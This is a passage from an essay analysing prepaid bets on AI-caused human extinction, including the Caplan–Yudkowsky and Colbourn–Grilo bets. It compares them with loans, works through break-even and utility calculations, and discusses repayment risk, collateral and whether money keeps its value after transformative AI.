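Solving the two conditions for the repayment gives the most the doom side will promise, A(1 + r)^T / (1 − p), and the least the survival side will accept, A(1 + r)^T / (1 − d). Here p is the doom side's estimate of the probability of the end, and d is the survival side's estimate of the probability of default. If both sides use the same interest rate, a deal is possible whenever p is larger than d, whatever the survival side thinks about the end.

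Suppose two people both think there is a 20% chance that the world will end within 12.96 years. Both use a 2% real rate, and the one betting on survival, who has savings, thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will default. In return for $100 today, the survival side wants a repayment of at least $136, and the doom side will promise up to $162. Any repayment in that range suits both, but Caplan's $200 is too much for the doom side. If the doom side uses a 5% rate because money is harder for them to get, they will promise up to $235, and $200 becomes acceptable.

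At those two rates, they could make a deal even if both were certain the world would survive. The doom side would then promise up to $188, more than the $136 the survival side wants.

Disagreement about the end doesn't guarantee a deal. Suppose the doom side puts the end at 50%, while the survival side thinks it is impossible but sees a 60% chance that someone with such beliefs will never pay. If both use a 2% rate, the doom side will promise no more than $259 and the survival side will want at least $323.

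People who agree about the end can still find terms they both accept, because the survival side would have saved the money and the doom side will spend it. If the survival side in the 20% example would also have spent the $100 at once, they would want at least $170 back. The doom side would still repay at most $162 at 2%, so the two sides could not agree on a bet.

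## How the bet differs from a loan

Banks make money by lending people's savings to others who want to spend, and a prepaid bet can involve the same payments as a bank loan.

### The same payments under another name

Suppose Ben gives Ann $100 today and she promises him $200 in ten years unless the world has ended. She could also borrow the $100 from a bank at 7.18% a year, with all the interest due after ten years.

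| | Bet with Ben | Loan from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Ann receives $100 | Ann receives $100 |
| The years in between | Nothing | Nothing |
| In ten years, if people are still there | Ann owes $200 | Ann owes $200 |
| In ten years, if everyone is dead | Ann owes nothing | Nobody is left to collect |

A loan agreement has no clause about extinction, but Jason, a forum user who commented on Colbourn's plans in 2024, argued that every contract contains one by implication, since nobody expects to meet their obligations after humanity has died out. He suggested that Colbourn might be offering a promissory note (a written promise to pay) backed by a mortgage. A judge might refuse to enforce the contract if it was gambling, but if it was a loan, the rules on lending would apply, including any legal limit on interest. Colbourn's standing offer to double people's money in five years works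 out at about 15% a year, which Jason thought might be too high.

A loan with one large payment at the end is a balloon loan, although iter.ca notes that the term more often means a loan on which the borrower pays interest along the way and repays the original sum at the end. If Ann goes bankrupt in year nine, her lender has received nothing, whereas a lender paid in regular instalments would have recovered some of the money. Most lenders who make such loans therefore want land as collateral. Balloon mortgages contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and fewer banks have offered them since, but some smaller lenders still do.

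The bet matches a loan exactly only if everyone dies. If some people and the bank survive a catastrophe, Ann still has to repay her loan, but she might owe Ben nothing under a test like bruce's billion-person threshold.

Unlike a bank debt, the $200 that Yudkowsky promised Caplan rises with inflation. One LessWrong user concluded that Yudkowsky had got a loan at a somewhat favourable rate, because he would have owed $213 to a bank charging 6%, but this comparison leaves out the inflation adjustment. With inflation at 2% a year, Yudkowsky would owe Caplan about $259, which is about $45 more than he would have owed the bank.

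In a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner asked, "If the world ends, do I have to pay back my mortgage?" He thought the purpose of the bet might be to put two prominent intellectuals' predictions on record in a way that people would notice, rather than to make money. Without that public side, he thought the bet was just a loan.

### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson had made a more damaging version of this point in 2007, in reply to Yudkowsky's gold contract. Yudkowsky hoped that a market in such contracts would produce an estimate of when the world would end, but Hanson answered that it would "just recover interest rates". An interest rate is the price of having something on one date instead of another. It depends on how much people prefer to have things sooner and on whether they believe they will have to keep their promises to pay later. Hanson thought it would be very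 hard to separate the two.

If Ann accepts $100 now in return for $200 in ten years, Ben can't tell from that alone whether she is betting on the end of the world or just borrowing money. She might need a new boiler and be willing to pay anyone 7.18% a year for the money. Or she might be a patient person who wouldn't normally pay more than 2%, but who thinks there is at least a 39% chance that the world will end first.

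She might also expect to die soon. Another reader pointed out in 2007 that an elderly hedonist who doesn't care about his heirs would take the money whatever he thought about the Singularity. A third reader expected the market to measure mostly the risk of personal disaster, since ageing and death are common and the end of the world is speculative. Yudkowsky replied that the contract could bind a person's estate, as the 2017 terms later did. Death then wouldn't cancel the debt, but people don't have much reason to think carefully today about a debt their heirs will pay in 2080.

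Yudkowsky also suggested that a market of people who were thinking about the Singularity might settle on a different interest rate from the usual one, which would be worth knowing. Hanson said he would like to see markets in very long-term interest rates, but he didn't see how anyone could make traders think about a particular topic, because they would think about whatever they expected to affect the price.

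Yudkowsky eventually added a note to his post saying that Hanson had pointed out why the idea wouldn't work. In *Betting on bad futures*, a 2012 LessWrong discussion of Jones's uninsurance policy, Yudkowsky called Hanson's objection "a bit knockdown" and thought he should have just said "Oops" at the time.

He still made the bet with Caplan more than four years later. That was consistent, because Hanson was objecting to the idea that a market price could reveal a date. When two named people bet, you can find out what one of them would pay to borrow elsewhere and how much worse the bet's terms are.

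### The case for borrowing instead

In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Zach Stein-Perlman said Colbourn had made a bad bet even if he was right about AI. Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI, and paid back about €15,000 after four years, an interest rate of about 10.7%. Instead he had promised €20,000 plus inflation in less than four years. He would owe nothing after extinction either way, and if people survived, the loan would cost him less. Stein-Perlman said the market for this bet was in effect the market for four-year personal loans.

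He also pointed out that Colbourn could give PauseAI €10,000 of his own. If Colbourn couldn't afford that, Grilo should worry about where €20,000 would come from in 2028.

Another suggestion in the thread was for people who already own shares. Someone with $20,000 of shares could sell them, spend $10,000, and use the other $10,000 plus $10,000 of borrowed money to buy $20,000 of shares again. Colbourn replied that a 50% fall in the market would wipe out such an investor, and that the borrowing fees could be high.

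Commenters on Econlib had reached a similar conclusion in 2012. One thought Jones's special insurance policy was unnecessary because a person could just take on debt with a long enough term. gwern agreed, since debt markets are enormous and easy to trade in, and added that a mortgage is especially convenient because the owner has to live somewhere before the apocalypse and gets both the house and the money. Maximum Liberty recommended a very large balloon mortgage on remote rural land from a distant bank. If society collapsed, the borrower would have the land and nobody would be asking for payment. He found it odd that survivalists were not deeply in debt, and wondered whether they were hedging their bets.

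In April 2026, Caplan wrote that he had never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and that anyone who took such a pessimistic view seriously "obviously" would. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had more gently suggested borrowing to people who expected transformative AI soon and could still borrow at low real rates.

### Why the doom side might not borrow

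Colbourn had applied for a mortgage on a house that he rented out, but failed to get one. He said that banks didn't care about millions in assets if the applicant had no stable income, and his rental income was small and irregular. He was able to borrow against cryptocurrency instead, through a lending system called Aave. He was paying about 10% interest, with no guarantee that it would stay below 15%, and thought that this might not be much better than the terms of the bet.

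At 10% interest, €10,000 would have grown to about €14,200 by January 2028, and at 15% to about €16,700. Both are well below the €20,000 Colbourn promised, even before the inflation adjustment. But a crypto lender requires collateral worth considerably more than the loan and can sell it if prices crash, while Grilo required only a signature. Colbourn promised some of the extra €3,300 to €5,800 in return for not having to tie up his assets.

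People without assets have fewer choices. A reader of the essay by Chow and colleagues argued that nobody will make an unsecured loan for holidays or donations if most of the money isn't due for at least 15 years, because most people who took one would default. Some student loans come close, but they only help people who want more education. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected more broadly that someone who spends a loan no longer has that money to repay it with, and that lenders won't advance much against a future salary because the borrower can declare bankruptcy. He knew of no loan that would let a person benefit substantially from predicting doom.

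This answer works well for someone who rents a flat and expects the end in 2045, but less well for a homeowner who expects it in 2029, since banks routinely make five-year loans and mortgages. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, has said he did some of this himself. His family put off repaying its student loans, and he bought a car on credit over the longest available term when he could have paid cash. He hadn't looked for bigger loans, but would take $10,000 at low interest if somebody offered it "on a silver platter". He was borrowing because of a belief about AI, but on a much smaller scale than Caplan had in mind.

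How much a pessimist should borrow depends on how certain they are. Someone who sees a 50% chance of the end within five years and borrows $500,000 at 8% has, by their own estimate, an even chance of surviving to owe about $735,000, which would bankrupt most people. One reader of *You can't really bet on doom*, a LessWrong post that replies to challenges like Caplan's, argued that even a person who is 95% sure of the end should plan for the other 5%, because that is when they will need their retirement savings. Caplan's "obviously" is justified for someone who is nearly certain of the end and knows when it will come.

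Getting the date right is a problem for almost everyone. In the post's example, someone bets on collapse by 2030, sees two years of record growth instead, and dies with everyone else in 2032. A borrower with the same forecast would spend those two years dealing with creditors.

The behaviour that would convince Caplan might also put off everyone else. *You can't really bet on doom* points out that many people who worry about AI are trying to persuade officials and donors to take them seriously. An official who learns that such a person has spent their pension on a farewell tour and a bunker stocked with food will probably end the conversation.

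The post also mentions research showing that people who learn they are dying change their spending surprisingly little, apart from medical costs. Many of them presumably believe their doctors, so not spending or borrowing is weak evidence of disbelief. The comparison isn't exact, because a dying person may want to leave money to their children, and someone who expects extinction has no such reason to save.

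Finally, a private loan does not send a public signal. Colbourn said the bet's value as a signal was "pretty important". He wanted to show how serious he was and to get people who dismissed the danger to risk money too. He had hoped to bet against somebody who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible, rather than someone like Grilo, who broadly shared his values. He also thought the sum had to be significant because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet.

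One reader thought it slightly bad to present a bet as a judgment about probabilities while expecting to lose money on it and hoping to make up the loss in publicity. Colbourn denied that he expected a loss. He thought there was a 50% chance he would never have to repay, and he expected his investments to more than double by 2028 if the world survived. But returns that high would be a reason to borrow at any rate below 20%, including from Aave.

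### What the bet adds to a loan

Grilo's rule was that the doom side should borrow from banks until another loan would be no cheaper than the bet, and then take money from both. He thought that someone who turns down a worthwhile bet because they could get a cheaper loan should be asking for more loans.

The bet therefore needs comparing with the cheapest loan that the doom side can still get. If the rate on that loan is b, borrowing A for T years costs A(1 + b)^T, and the bet costs B. The difference,

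premium = B − A(1 + b)^T,

is what the doom side pays for betting instead of borrowing. Here is the premium for Grilo's terms, €10,000 for 3.67 years, at two bank rates. All the figures are after inflation.

| | Bank lends at 6% | Bank lends at 21% |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment to the bank | €12,400 | €20,100 |
| Repayment under the bet | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Premium | €7,600 | −€100 |
| Owed after extinction | Nothing to either | Nothing to either |

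A person who can borrow at 6% has no financial reason to take the bet, however likely they think extinction is. Extinction would cancel either debt, and if humanity survives, repaying the bank costs €7,600 less. Under the break-even formula, the bet is worth taking at a 6% rate for anyone who puts the chance of extinction above 38%, but the formula compares the bet with having no deal at all, rather than with a loan.

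Someone who accepts the bet anyway must want something the bank doesn't offer, such as publicity or freedom from collateral. The premium is the part of the contract that works as a bet on doom, since they pay it only if the world survives. The more likely they think the end is, the less they expect to pay for the publicity or other benefit. A person who is sure of survival expects to pay the full €7,600, someone at Colbourn's 50% expects to pay €3,800, and someone who is 95% sure of the end expects to pay €380.

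If a bank loan would carry 21% interest, the bet includes no premium, because it costs €100 less than the loan. Someone with a bad credit record could sensibly accept the bet without ever having thought about human extinction.

The LessWrong user who compared Yudkowsky's bet with a 6% loan thought at first that a larger repayment would solve the problem. If Yudkowsky had to repay $400 instead of $200, about half of the repayment would be interest and the rest would be a real bet at 2:1. The user soon saw that this doesn't work for someone who can borrow from a bank. A higher repayment means a larger premium, which gives the doom side more reason to take the biggest bank loan available and ignore Caplan.

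### Whether the lender should know

If the doom side borrows from a bank, the bank probably doesn't know that its customer expects never to repay. In 2007, Yudkowsky counted this difference in favor of his gold contract, which "wouldn't be quite so unethical" as taking a banker's money while expecting never to repay it. He said he wouldn't be comfortable taking out a loan due in 2080 on the theory that the Singularity would come first, unless both parties explicitly understood that this was his reason. He would also want a clause cancelling the debt after a good AI transition, even if markets survived it.

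Another reader strongly disagreed, comparing the borrower to a bank that studies public data and concludes that prices are about to fall sharply. Falling prices would make a fixed-rate mortgage much more expensive for the customer in real terms, but nobody expects the bank to mention its forecast when the customer signs. The reader argued that a borrower who expects the Singularity likewise just has a different opinion about the future and needn't explain it. The reader made an exception for someone with private information, such as knowledge that a superintelligent AI on their home computer was ready to be released.

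The question came up again after Grilo encouraged people to ask those with extreme views on AI whether they were taking out loans to donate more. Another forum user replied that "fraud is bad". Jason answered that borrowing isn't fraud if the borrower intends to repay, and will be able to, should the world survive. Habryka's point about spending the money makes the second condition hard to meet. Grilo thought people should generally repay their loans and be open about their views, but as a utilitarian he thought not repaying could be acceptable if it did enough good.

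The bank can lose money because of the borrower's belief only if the belief is wrong and the borrower has spent everything. A user in *Betting on bad futures* observed that expecting the world to end next year is evidence that a person can't be trusted with a loan, so a bank that knew of this belief might well refuse to lend.

This hardly matters for a mortgage, because the bank can take the house, so the reader's argument about differing opinions is persuasive there. It is much less persuasive for an unsecured loan that the borrower spends with no plan for repaying it, because the bank is relying on the borrower to have one. Caplan and Grilo, by contrast, knew what the other party believed before they paid, and could have refused or asked for more.

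## Who gains from early payment, and who can repay

Caplan describes the doom side's winnings as "extra spending money during the Last Days". That money is worth having only if the doom side spends more before the end than it would have without the bet. People with savings can already spend more without promising to repay double.

### Why a saver loses

In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Zach Stein-Perlman claimed that betting on doom "can't possibly be good for you" unless you plan to spend everything you own by the repayment date. Stein-Perlman thought people were adding up the money the bettor has over the years, when they should be adding up what the bettor consumes. Stein-Perlman allowed only one other exception, for a bettor who expects very high investment returns, but thought that person was really betting on the returns.

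An Econlib reader called Johnson85 had noticed the same problem in 2012. Garett Jones had suggested that, with some work, people could sell uninsurance policies up to the value of everything they own. Johnson85 replied that they could just as well sell what they own and spend the proceeds, aiming to have nothing left when the world ends.

A LessWrong user later applied the argument to Yudkowsky. Spending Caplan's $100 adds to Yudkowsky's lifetime spending only if he has already spent everything else he owns, which means bankrupting himself. If he invests the $100, he keeps it only if the world ends, when investments are worthless.

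A small example shows when this objection is right. Clara and Ed both think the world has a 30% chance of surviving, and somebody offers each of them $10,000 now against $20,000 later. To keep things simple, there are only two periods, now and later, with no interest and no inflation. Well-being rises with the logarithm of spending, and the later period counts only if the world is still there:

well-being = ln(spending now) + 0.3 × ln(spending later)

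At zero interest, the break-even formula says that anyone who puts the end above 50% should accept. Clara and Ed put it at 70%.

Clara is retired, with $200,000 in savings and no more income to come. Her best plan without the bet is to spend about $153,800 now and keep $46,200 in case the world survives. If she takes the bet, she receives $10,000 but has to set aside $20,000 to repay it, so she has $190,000 to divide between now and later and spends less in both periods. If she wants to spend an extra $10,000 now, she can take it from her savings and have $10,000 less later, rather than $20,000 less.

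This is true whatever her estimate of the danger, as long as she means to repay. At 99% she would still be better off spending her own money. If she were certain the world would end, she could spend the whole $210,000 and come out ahead, but then she would have nothing to repay with.

Ed has $100,000 now and will earn another $100,000 later, but nobody will lend him anything against his future pay. He would like to spend $153,800 now, as Clara does, and he can't. The bet lets him spend $110,000 now and leaves him $80,000 later, which changes his well-being by

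ln 1.1 + 0.3 × ln 0.8 = 0.095 − 0.067 = +0.028.

This is worth about as much to him as a gift of $2,900 today. If he thought the world had a 60% chance of surviving, the second term would double to −0.134 and he would lose by taking the bet.

| | Spends now | Spends later, if the world survives | Change in well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara, no bet | $153,800 | $46,200 | |
| Clara, with the bet | $146,200 | $43,800 | −0.067 |
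| Ed, no bet | $100,000 | $100,000 | |
| Ed, with the bet | $110,000 | $80,000 | +0.028 |
| Ed, with the bet, if survival is 60% likely | $110,000 | $80,000 | −0.039 |

Ed breaks even if he thinks the world has a 57% chance of ending, rather than the 50% the formula gives. The formula treats every dollar as equally useful, but the $20,000 comes out of a year when he will be short of money, so losing it hurts him more. For a smaller bet of $1,000 against $2,000, he breaks even at just under 51%.

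One of Caplan's readers couldn't understand why believers in AI doom weren't betting him much more money, since it looked like an easy way to enjoy the end times. Ed's case suggests that part of the reason is the chance of having to repay. He puts the chance of the end at 70%, which leaves a 30% chance that he will have to live on what is left after repaying. On these terms, the best amount for him to take is about $15,400, and taking more than about $28,000 leaves him worse off than not betting.

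### A cushion, a salary or a house

Yudkowsky differs from both Clara and Ed, and the replies on LessWrong were mostly about which of them he resembles. One user argued that people value having money as well as spending it. An extra $100 protects Yudkowsky against running out of money throughout the bet, even if he never spends it. The critic thought this benefit was very small compared with what Yudkowsky would lose if the world survived.

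The cushion does benefit Yudkowsky, because he might otherwise run short before 2030 and be in Ed's position for a while, but the chance of that is small for somebody with a year's expenses in the bank. The same user made a better point, that Yudkowsky could plan to earn the $200 back shortly before the deadline. He would then repay the money out of pay that he can't spend yet, as Ed does, and wouldn't have to hold back any savings.

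A user in another LessWrong discussion suggested making repayment easier by letting the person who bet on doom pay a year after the deadline. If the world survived, a believer who had spent everything would have that year to earn the money. The user admitted that people might find it hard to earn money by then.

Wealth that its owner can't easily spend has a similar effect to future pay. Johnson85 conceded that a homeowner might not be able to turn the last 20% of a house's value into cash, and that a bet might get around this. Colbourn had a house he couldn't mortgage and was nearly always fully invested. But much of what he held was cryptocurrency, which he could sell in an afternoon, and he expected to be worth between $500,000 and $100 million in 2027. He could have raised €10,000 without Grilo's help. Financially, he was much closer to Clara, so if the bet was good for him, it must have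 been for some other reason.

### Spending the money on prevention

One reader of Grilo's post called the bet "a sure-loss situation" for Colbourn, who would have to pay if he was wrong and would be dead if he was right. Another reader replied that Colbourn was using the money to try to prevent AI doom, or at least delay it. Colbourn agreed that this was his main reason, and thought money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028.

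Unlike spending on holidays, spending on prevention can change the probability of the outcome being bet on. If PauseAI's campaign saved the world, Colbourn would owe Grilo €20,000, and would presumably be glad to pay.

People might reasonably spend very large sums on prevention. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated the amount for the United States as a whole in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. At the same value, it would be worth paying $10,000 to lower your own risk of death by one in a thousand. Somebody who cared equally about all eight billion people would pay $10,000 to lower everyone's risk by one in eight trillion.

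With numbers like these, almost any bet is worth taking, even on far worse terms than Colbourn's, so we can't use them to judge whether his bet was a good way to raise the money. Clara's problem also applies here, since Colbourn could have given PauseAI €10,000 of his own and the campaign would have received the same amount.

Whether the bet was cheaper for Colbourn than giving away his own money depends on what his investments would earn. Suppose they multiply by g before January 2028 if people survive. Giving away €10,000 in 2024 then leaves him €10,000 × g poorer, while the bet leaves him €20,000 poorer, both after inflation. At the 1.2 that Grilo assumed for global stocks, the gift costs €12,000 and the bet is a poor choice. If g is above 2, the bet is cheaper. Colbourn expected his money to more than double, and said it would be enough if one in ten of his start-up investments took off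 or his crypto doubled again. If he was right, his case fits Stein-Perlman's exception for people who are betting on high returns.

Grilo suggested that donors multiply the good a euro will do if the world survives by the chance that it survives, and keep their money invested only if it will grow faster than that product falls. Colbourn put his chance of ever having to repay at about 50%. By Grilo's rule, his money had to double by 2028 for waiting to be as good as giving in 2024, even if campaigning stayed as effective. If he was right that early campaigning does much more good, his money had to more than double.

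The rule supports giving early, but it applies to Colbourn's own money as much as to Grilo's. The case for using Grilo's money is strongest when the donor has already given all the money they can access, and it is stronger still if the repayment will be put to good use. A reader noted that the bet might suit someone who valued donations to animal charities above most other uses of money. Colbourn said he would have made the bet whatever Grilo planned to do with his winnings, but that he very much approved of Grilo's plan to donate them to such charities.

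The survival side may also value what the prepayment buys. Nick Laing, commenting on the gift deed that bruce published, said he would love to make AI doom even a minuscule fraction of a percent less likely while earning his favourite charity more than the market would. Another forum user thought the bet gave people like Grilo a stronger interest in slowing AI down, though probably only slightly. With €20,000 at stake, this added interest must be tiny compared with Grilo's interest in staying alive.

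### When money stops being useful

Money for prevention is useful only if it arrives while prevention is still possible. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it by much. This could come years before any AI takes over. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still safely contained, but nobody knows how to give it the right goals, and competitors are about to build and release their own. In another, much weaker AI systems are making so much money that slowing down has become politically impossible. In a third, AI is good at very little except persuasion, but it has made public debate too tribal for any government to take the danger seriously. People might also lose control gradually rather than on a single date.

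In 2020, Kokotajlo thought there was about a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030. He wrote that money was valuable to him only before that point, so a bet that paid him afterwards was worth approximately nothing. Payment in advance didn't change his mind, because he could borrow money more cheaply than by taking such a bet.

All the prepaid contracts depend on whether people are still alive, not on whether the point of no return has passed. The doom side can therefore be right that extinction has become unavoidable and still have to pay. If the point of no return comes in 2027 and extinction follows in 2029, Colbourn will still owe Grilo €20,000 in January 2028.

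How bad this is depends on what the bettor wants the money for. Someone who wants to enjoy life until the end loses €20,000 of enjoyment, but someone who wants money only to prevent the end loses nothing they value by repaying, because the €20,000 could no longer prevent anything. For the second person, p in the break-even formula should be the chance that the point of no return comes before the repayment date, which can be much higher than the chance of extinction by then. Kokotajlo's argument therefore makes prepaid bets look better for that person than the usual calculation does, provided they spend the prepayment early enough.

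Few people want money only for campaigning. One reader asked Kokotajlo whether he would still want money for himself and the people he loved if the decline after the point of no return was slow. He answered that he would probably be fine, since he was unlikely to have spent everything by then.

His more practical difficulty was that he didn't think money could buy what he needed. He had enough to continue his research, but he wanted knowledge about what was coming and capable people who would work on the problem as if time were short. Colbourn, by contrast, had found an organisation that he thought could use €10,000 to reduce the risk immediately.

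In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (kokotajlod, 2020), Kokotajlo looked for bets that would win him something other than money. He would pay someone whose AI timelines were longer than his, and if they later came to agree with him, they would say so publicly and give him a platform. Or he would pay them for a recorded two-hour conversation about their disagreement, with a coupon for another one later.

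His most ambitious idea was a prepaid bet in working hours. For five years, the other person would spend a share of their working time on projects he chose. He would then spend the same share of his working time on projects they chose, for the rest of his life. If the world ended in year six, he would have received five years of help and given back very little.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who expected AI to take longer, said he would accept the platform bet but would probably admit he had been wrong anyway. He priced the four hours of conversations at up to $4,000. He turned down the exchange of work because he thought he might be ten to a hundred times less effective on projects he didn't believe in. Paying in money avoids this problem, since the money's value doesn't depend on what the payer believes.

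### Whether the survival side gets its money back

The survival side worries that the doom side won't be able to repay. The doom side benefits from the prepayment by spending it, and money it has spent isn't available for repayment. iter.ca calls this risk significant.

A reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 gold proposal described the extreme case of a diehard believer in the apocalypse, who won't plan to own anything the day after it and might give everything to their church or lose it in Las Vegas. Lawyers call such a person judgment proof, because a creditor can win in court and still collect nothing. Bankruptcy law would then let the believer start again without the debt, even if they later earned enough to pay it.

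One LessWrong user proposed in *Betting on bad futures* that if the world doesn't end, the person who predicted it should return the money with interest and a penalty for being wrong. But a penalty doesn't help if the person has no money left, and a larger penalty gives them more reason to go bankrupt.

Ed is safer to bet with than Clara, provided he keeps his job. He gains from the bet and can still repay the money because his salary arrives after the deadline. Clara could repay it too, but she has no financial reason to bet unless she plans to default, which would leave her with $210,000 to spend instead of $200,000. So when a wealthy person wants to bet on doom purely for the money, whoever is betting on survival has reason to question whether that person will repay.

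Colbourn was offended by the idea that he might spend everything and not pay. He said this would be good for him only if he were "an immoral sociopath" who didn't care what people thought of him. A forum user called Sasha, who didn't believe in AI doom and was thinking about making similar bets, wasn't reassured. Sasha argued that a couple of years with a bad reputation would hardly matter to a selfish person who thought everyone was about to die. An altruist who thought that more money might prevent the end should arguably spend it all and deal with the embarrassment later. Sasha concluded that it seemed irrational for anyone to accept such a bet in good faith.

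Colbourn answered that he thought the world was only "maybe 60% doomed", and that the danger had arisen because people grabbed short-term gains at everyone else's expense. Grilo had considered whether Colbourn might keep the money to fight AI risk, but thought it unlikely. He expected the world to look about as dangerous in 2028 as it did in 2024, so he didn't expect Colbourn to be much more worried by then.

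This doesn't quite answer Sasha. If Colbourn is as worried in January 2028 as he was in 2024, he will think the €20,000 could still help prevent the end of the world, which is why he wanted the first €10,000. Grilo is relying on him to keep his promise even if he thinks the money is badly needed elsewhere. People do keep such promises, and the amount is small for Colbourn, but Grilo's confidence depends much more on his judgment of Colbourn's character than on any incentive in the contract.

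### Security and what it costs

Lenders normally protect themselves by requiring collateral. Garett Jones thought the real barrier for prophets of doom was their own trustworthiness, and expected lawyers and insurers to help. David N, an Econlib reader, asked to hear of any insurer that would pay before an event, since it was hard enough to get them to pay afterwards.

Escrow would protect the survival side completely but make the bet useless to Ed. He would receive $10,000 and have to lock up $20,000, leaving him $90,000 to spend now instead of the $100,000 he would have if he refused. Clara could lock up $20,000 without much trouble because she planned to save more than that anyway, but the bet makes her poorer with or without escrow.

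Commenters on Grilo's bet had the same argument about a bet made with real money. One told Colbourn that he would do better to give PauseAI a sum directly than to lock up and eventually lose twice as much to get it the same sum. Colbourn replied that he put the chance of surviving the next five years at about 50% and planned to hold about half of his money for longer than that. Pledging some of that half would therefore not reduce his spending during those years. That is a good answer to the complaint about locking money up, but he would still be paying back twice what he received.

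**Crypto contracts.** A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and releases them according to set rules. For a bet on extinction, the program could simply pay the survival side on the agreed date, since if everyone has died it doesn't matter where the money goes. Colbourn saw two problems. The parties have to trust the program, and because crypto prices can collapse, he would have to lock up far more than he owed. To keep $20,000 covered through a 50% fall, he would need to pledge $40,000, four times the $10,000 he received.

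**Third-party escrow.** Colbourn also considered ordinary escrow, but the parties would need an agent they both would trust for years, and he preferred to hold crypto. The website Long Bets holds stakes for long-range predictions and pays the winner's chosen charity, but its bets are at even money, and the doom side would get nothing before the end. Arranging a bet there can also be difficult. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, gwern expected most of the people whose predictions looked worth betting against to back out, quibble about technicalities or delay as long as possible.

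Property is the most promising security in theory, because the owner can keep living in it or renting it out while it secures the debt. One of several people who offered to bet against Colbourn would consider a bet of $1,000 to $10,000 if it was secured by a building or another asset that was hard to sell. Colbourn was willing to sell his rental house in Manchester, if necessary, to pay off a bet of up to $250,000. But someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a betting contract secured by the house would not be enforceable.

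That is second-hand advice about one country, and nobody in the discussion cited a statute or a case. Jason, who had raised the question of gambling and lending law, urged everyone to consult a lawyer where Colbourn lived. He said any claim on the house would need the full formalities for lending against property, which exist to make sure the borrower understands the risk and to warn other lenders of the earlier claim. Even then, in many places a creditor with some kinds of claim can't easily force the sale of a person's main home. The creditor might have to wait until the owner decided to sell, and then collect only what was left after others had taken their share.

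Colbourn preferred to offer his public reputation as security. He said he valued it more than the sums he was betting, but recognised that he couldn't expect strangers to take his word for it. Reputation costs nothing to pledge, and Caplan relied on it in both of his bets. It is stronger security when a person makes several public bets, because somebody who fails to pay Grilo will struggle to get anyone else to bet. Sasha's objection still applies, though, to someone who thinks the end is only a year or two later than they had predicted.

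Colbourn found that trust was less of a problem when the money went to charity. Grilo said Colbourn's altruistic motive made him more confident of being repaid. Sending €10,000 to PauseAI also felt much like the large donations Grilo was used to making, and it made the bet easier to justify to his family.

Paying a charity directly proves that the doom side hasn't spent the money on a holiday. It also means that a default would hurt the lender less, if they see some value in the charity's work. Repayment is no safer, though, since PauseAI will have spent the money and doesn't owe Grilo anything. Jason suggested using a charity for the repayment too, with Colbourn giving an unrelated charity a written promise to pay, backed by a registered claim on the house. He called this "off-the-wall" and said that it would also need a lawyer.

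**Instalments.** Under the 2025 deed, the first repayment of $3,125 reduces bruce's possible loss from the original $5,000 to $1,875, ignoring inflation and interest. But Colbourn has to repay more than 40% of the total after sixteen months, so he has less time to benefit from having the money. Sasha thought instalments made sense for someone who would pay them out of earnings, but not for someone whose income came from investing money they already had, since a believer in doom shouldn't have much money left by the end.

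A deed is a formal document that can make a promise binding in some legal systems even if the other party gives nothing in return. Doubts about enforceability seemed to be keeping other people from making similar arrangements, so bruce published a template for a gift deed, drafted by Tyrone-Jay Barugh. The deed describes two gifts and avoids the word "wager", but bruce warned that this was no guarantee. It was the most accessible option, and someone whose main aim was to win in court might have drafted it differently.

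bruce also suggested that the parties could set the repayment as the value of a certain number of shares in an American stock index fund. The survival side would then get whatever the market had earned, plus the agreed extra, and wouldn't have to guess at future returns when setting the terms. It would be harder on the doom side, which would owe the most after a boom. That might be fine for someone like Colbourn, whose own investments should do well in the same years, but very hard on Ed. bruce didn't know how such a clause would affect the deed's standing in court.

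Nobody seems to have taken any of these contracts to court. Colbourn's debt to Grilo and his second payment to bruce are both due in January 2028. He owes Grilo €20,000 plus inflation, which will be by far the largest repayment anyone has yet had to make on a bet of this kind.

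## Futures in which people survive but money loses its value

Grilo's bet with Colbourn assumes that €20,000 will still be worth having in January 2028. That is a safe assumption for someone who expects 2028 to look much like 2024, but many people who bet on AI expect it to transform the economy. If they are right, a winner could survive, be paid in full and still gain very little.

### How a living winner can gain nothing

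Abundance is one reason money could lose its value. If robots make nearly everything for next to nothing, as Musk expects, there may not be much left for an extra $40,000 to buy. The Daily Economy's *No, AI Won't Make Money Obsolete* gives the usual reply that computers can't create more land in New York or Tokyo, or more hours of a skilled surgeon's time, and people will still need a way to decide who gets them. This is a good argument that money will continue to exist, but a bettor's $40,000 may still cover little of the price of a flat in Tokyo if everyone else has also become rich.

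Winners may also be unable to keep what they win. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a LessWrong post, accepts that capital will probably matter more after AGI but doubts that today's owners can count on keeping theirs. The French king had to care about the nobility, and the nobility about the peasants, partly because of what they produced. Once AI does the work, a state has much less reason to look after anyone. In a related forum debate, one user added that governments might tax and redistribute the gains, that a war over AGI might destroy them, or that favour with whoever controls the AIs might matter more than savings. Output could be growing fast in all of these cases, except perhaps the war.

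The same user thought that people might one day buy planets for the price of a house. At that level of wealth, owning a whole planet would hardly be better than owning half of one, and winning an old bet would make no difference. Another user objected that this depends on what money can buy. If it buys extra years of life, someone with twice as much might live twice as long.

### The case that capital will matter more

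Other people expect transformative AI to make wealth more important. Most people now live on wages, and AI could let capital (factories, data centres, software and the money to pay for them) do the work that earns those wages. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* therefore calls the claim that money won't matter "most likely completely incorrect". In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) think full automation will probably make inequality grow indefinitely, until the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors own almost everything.

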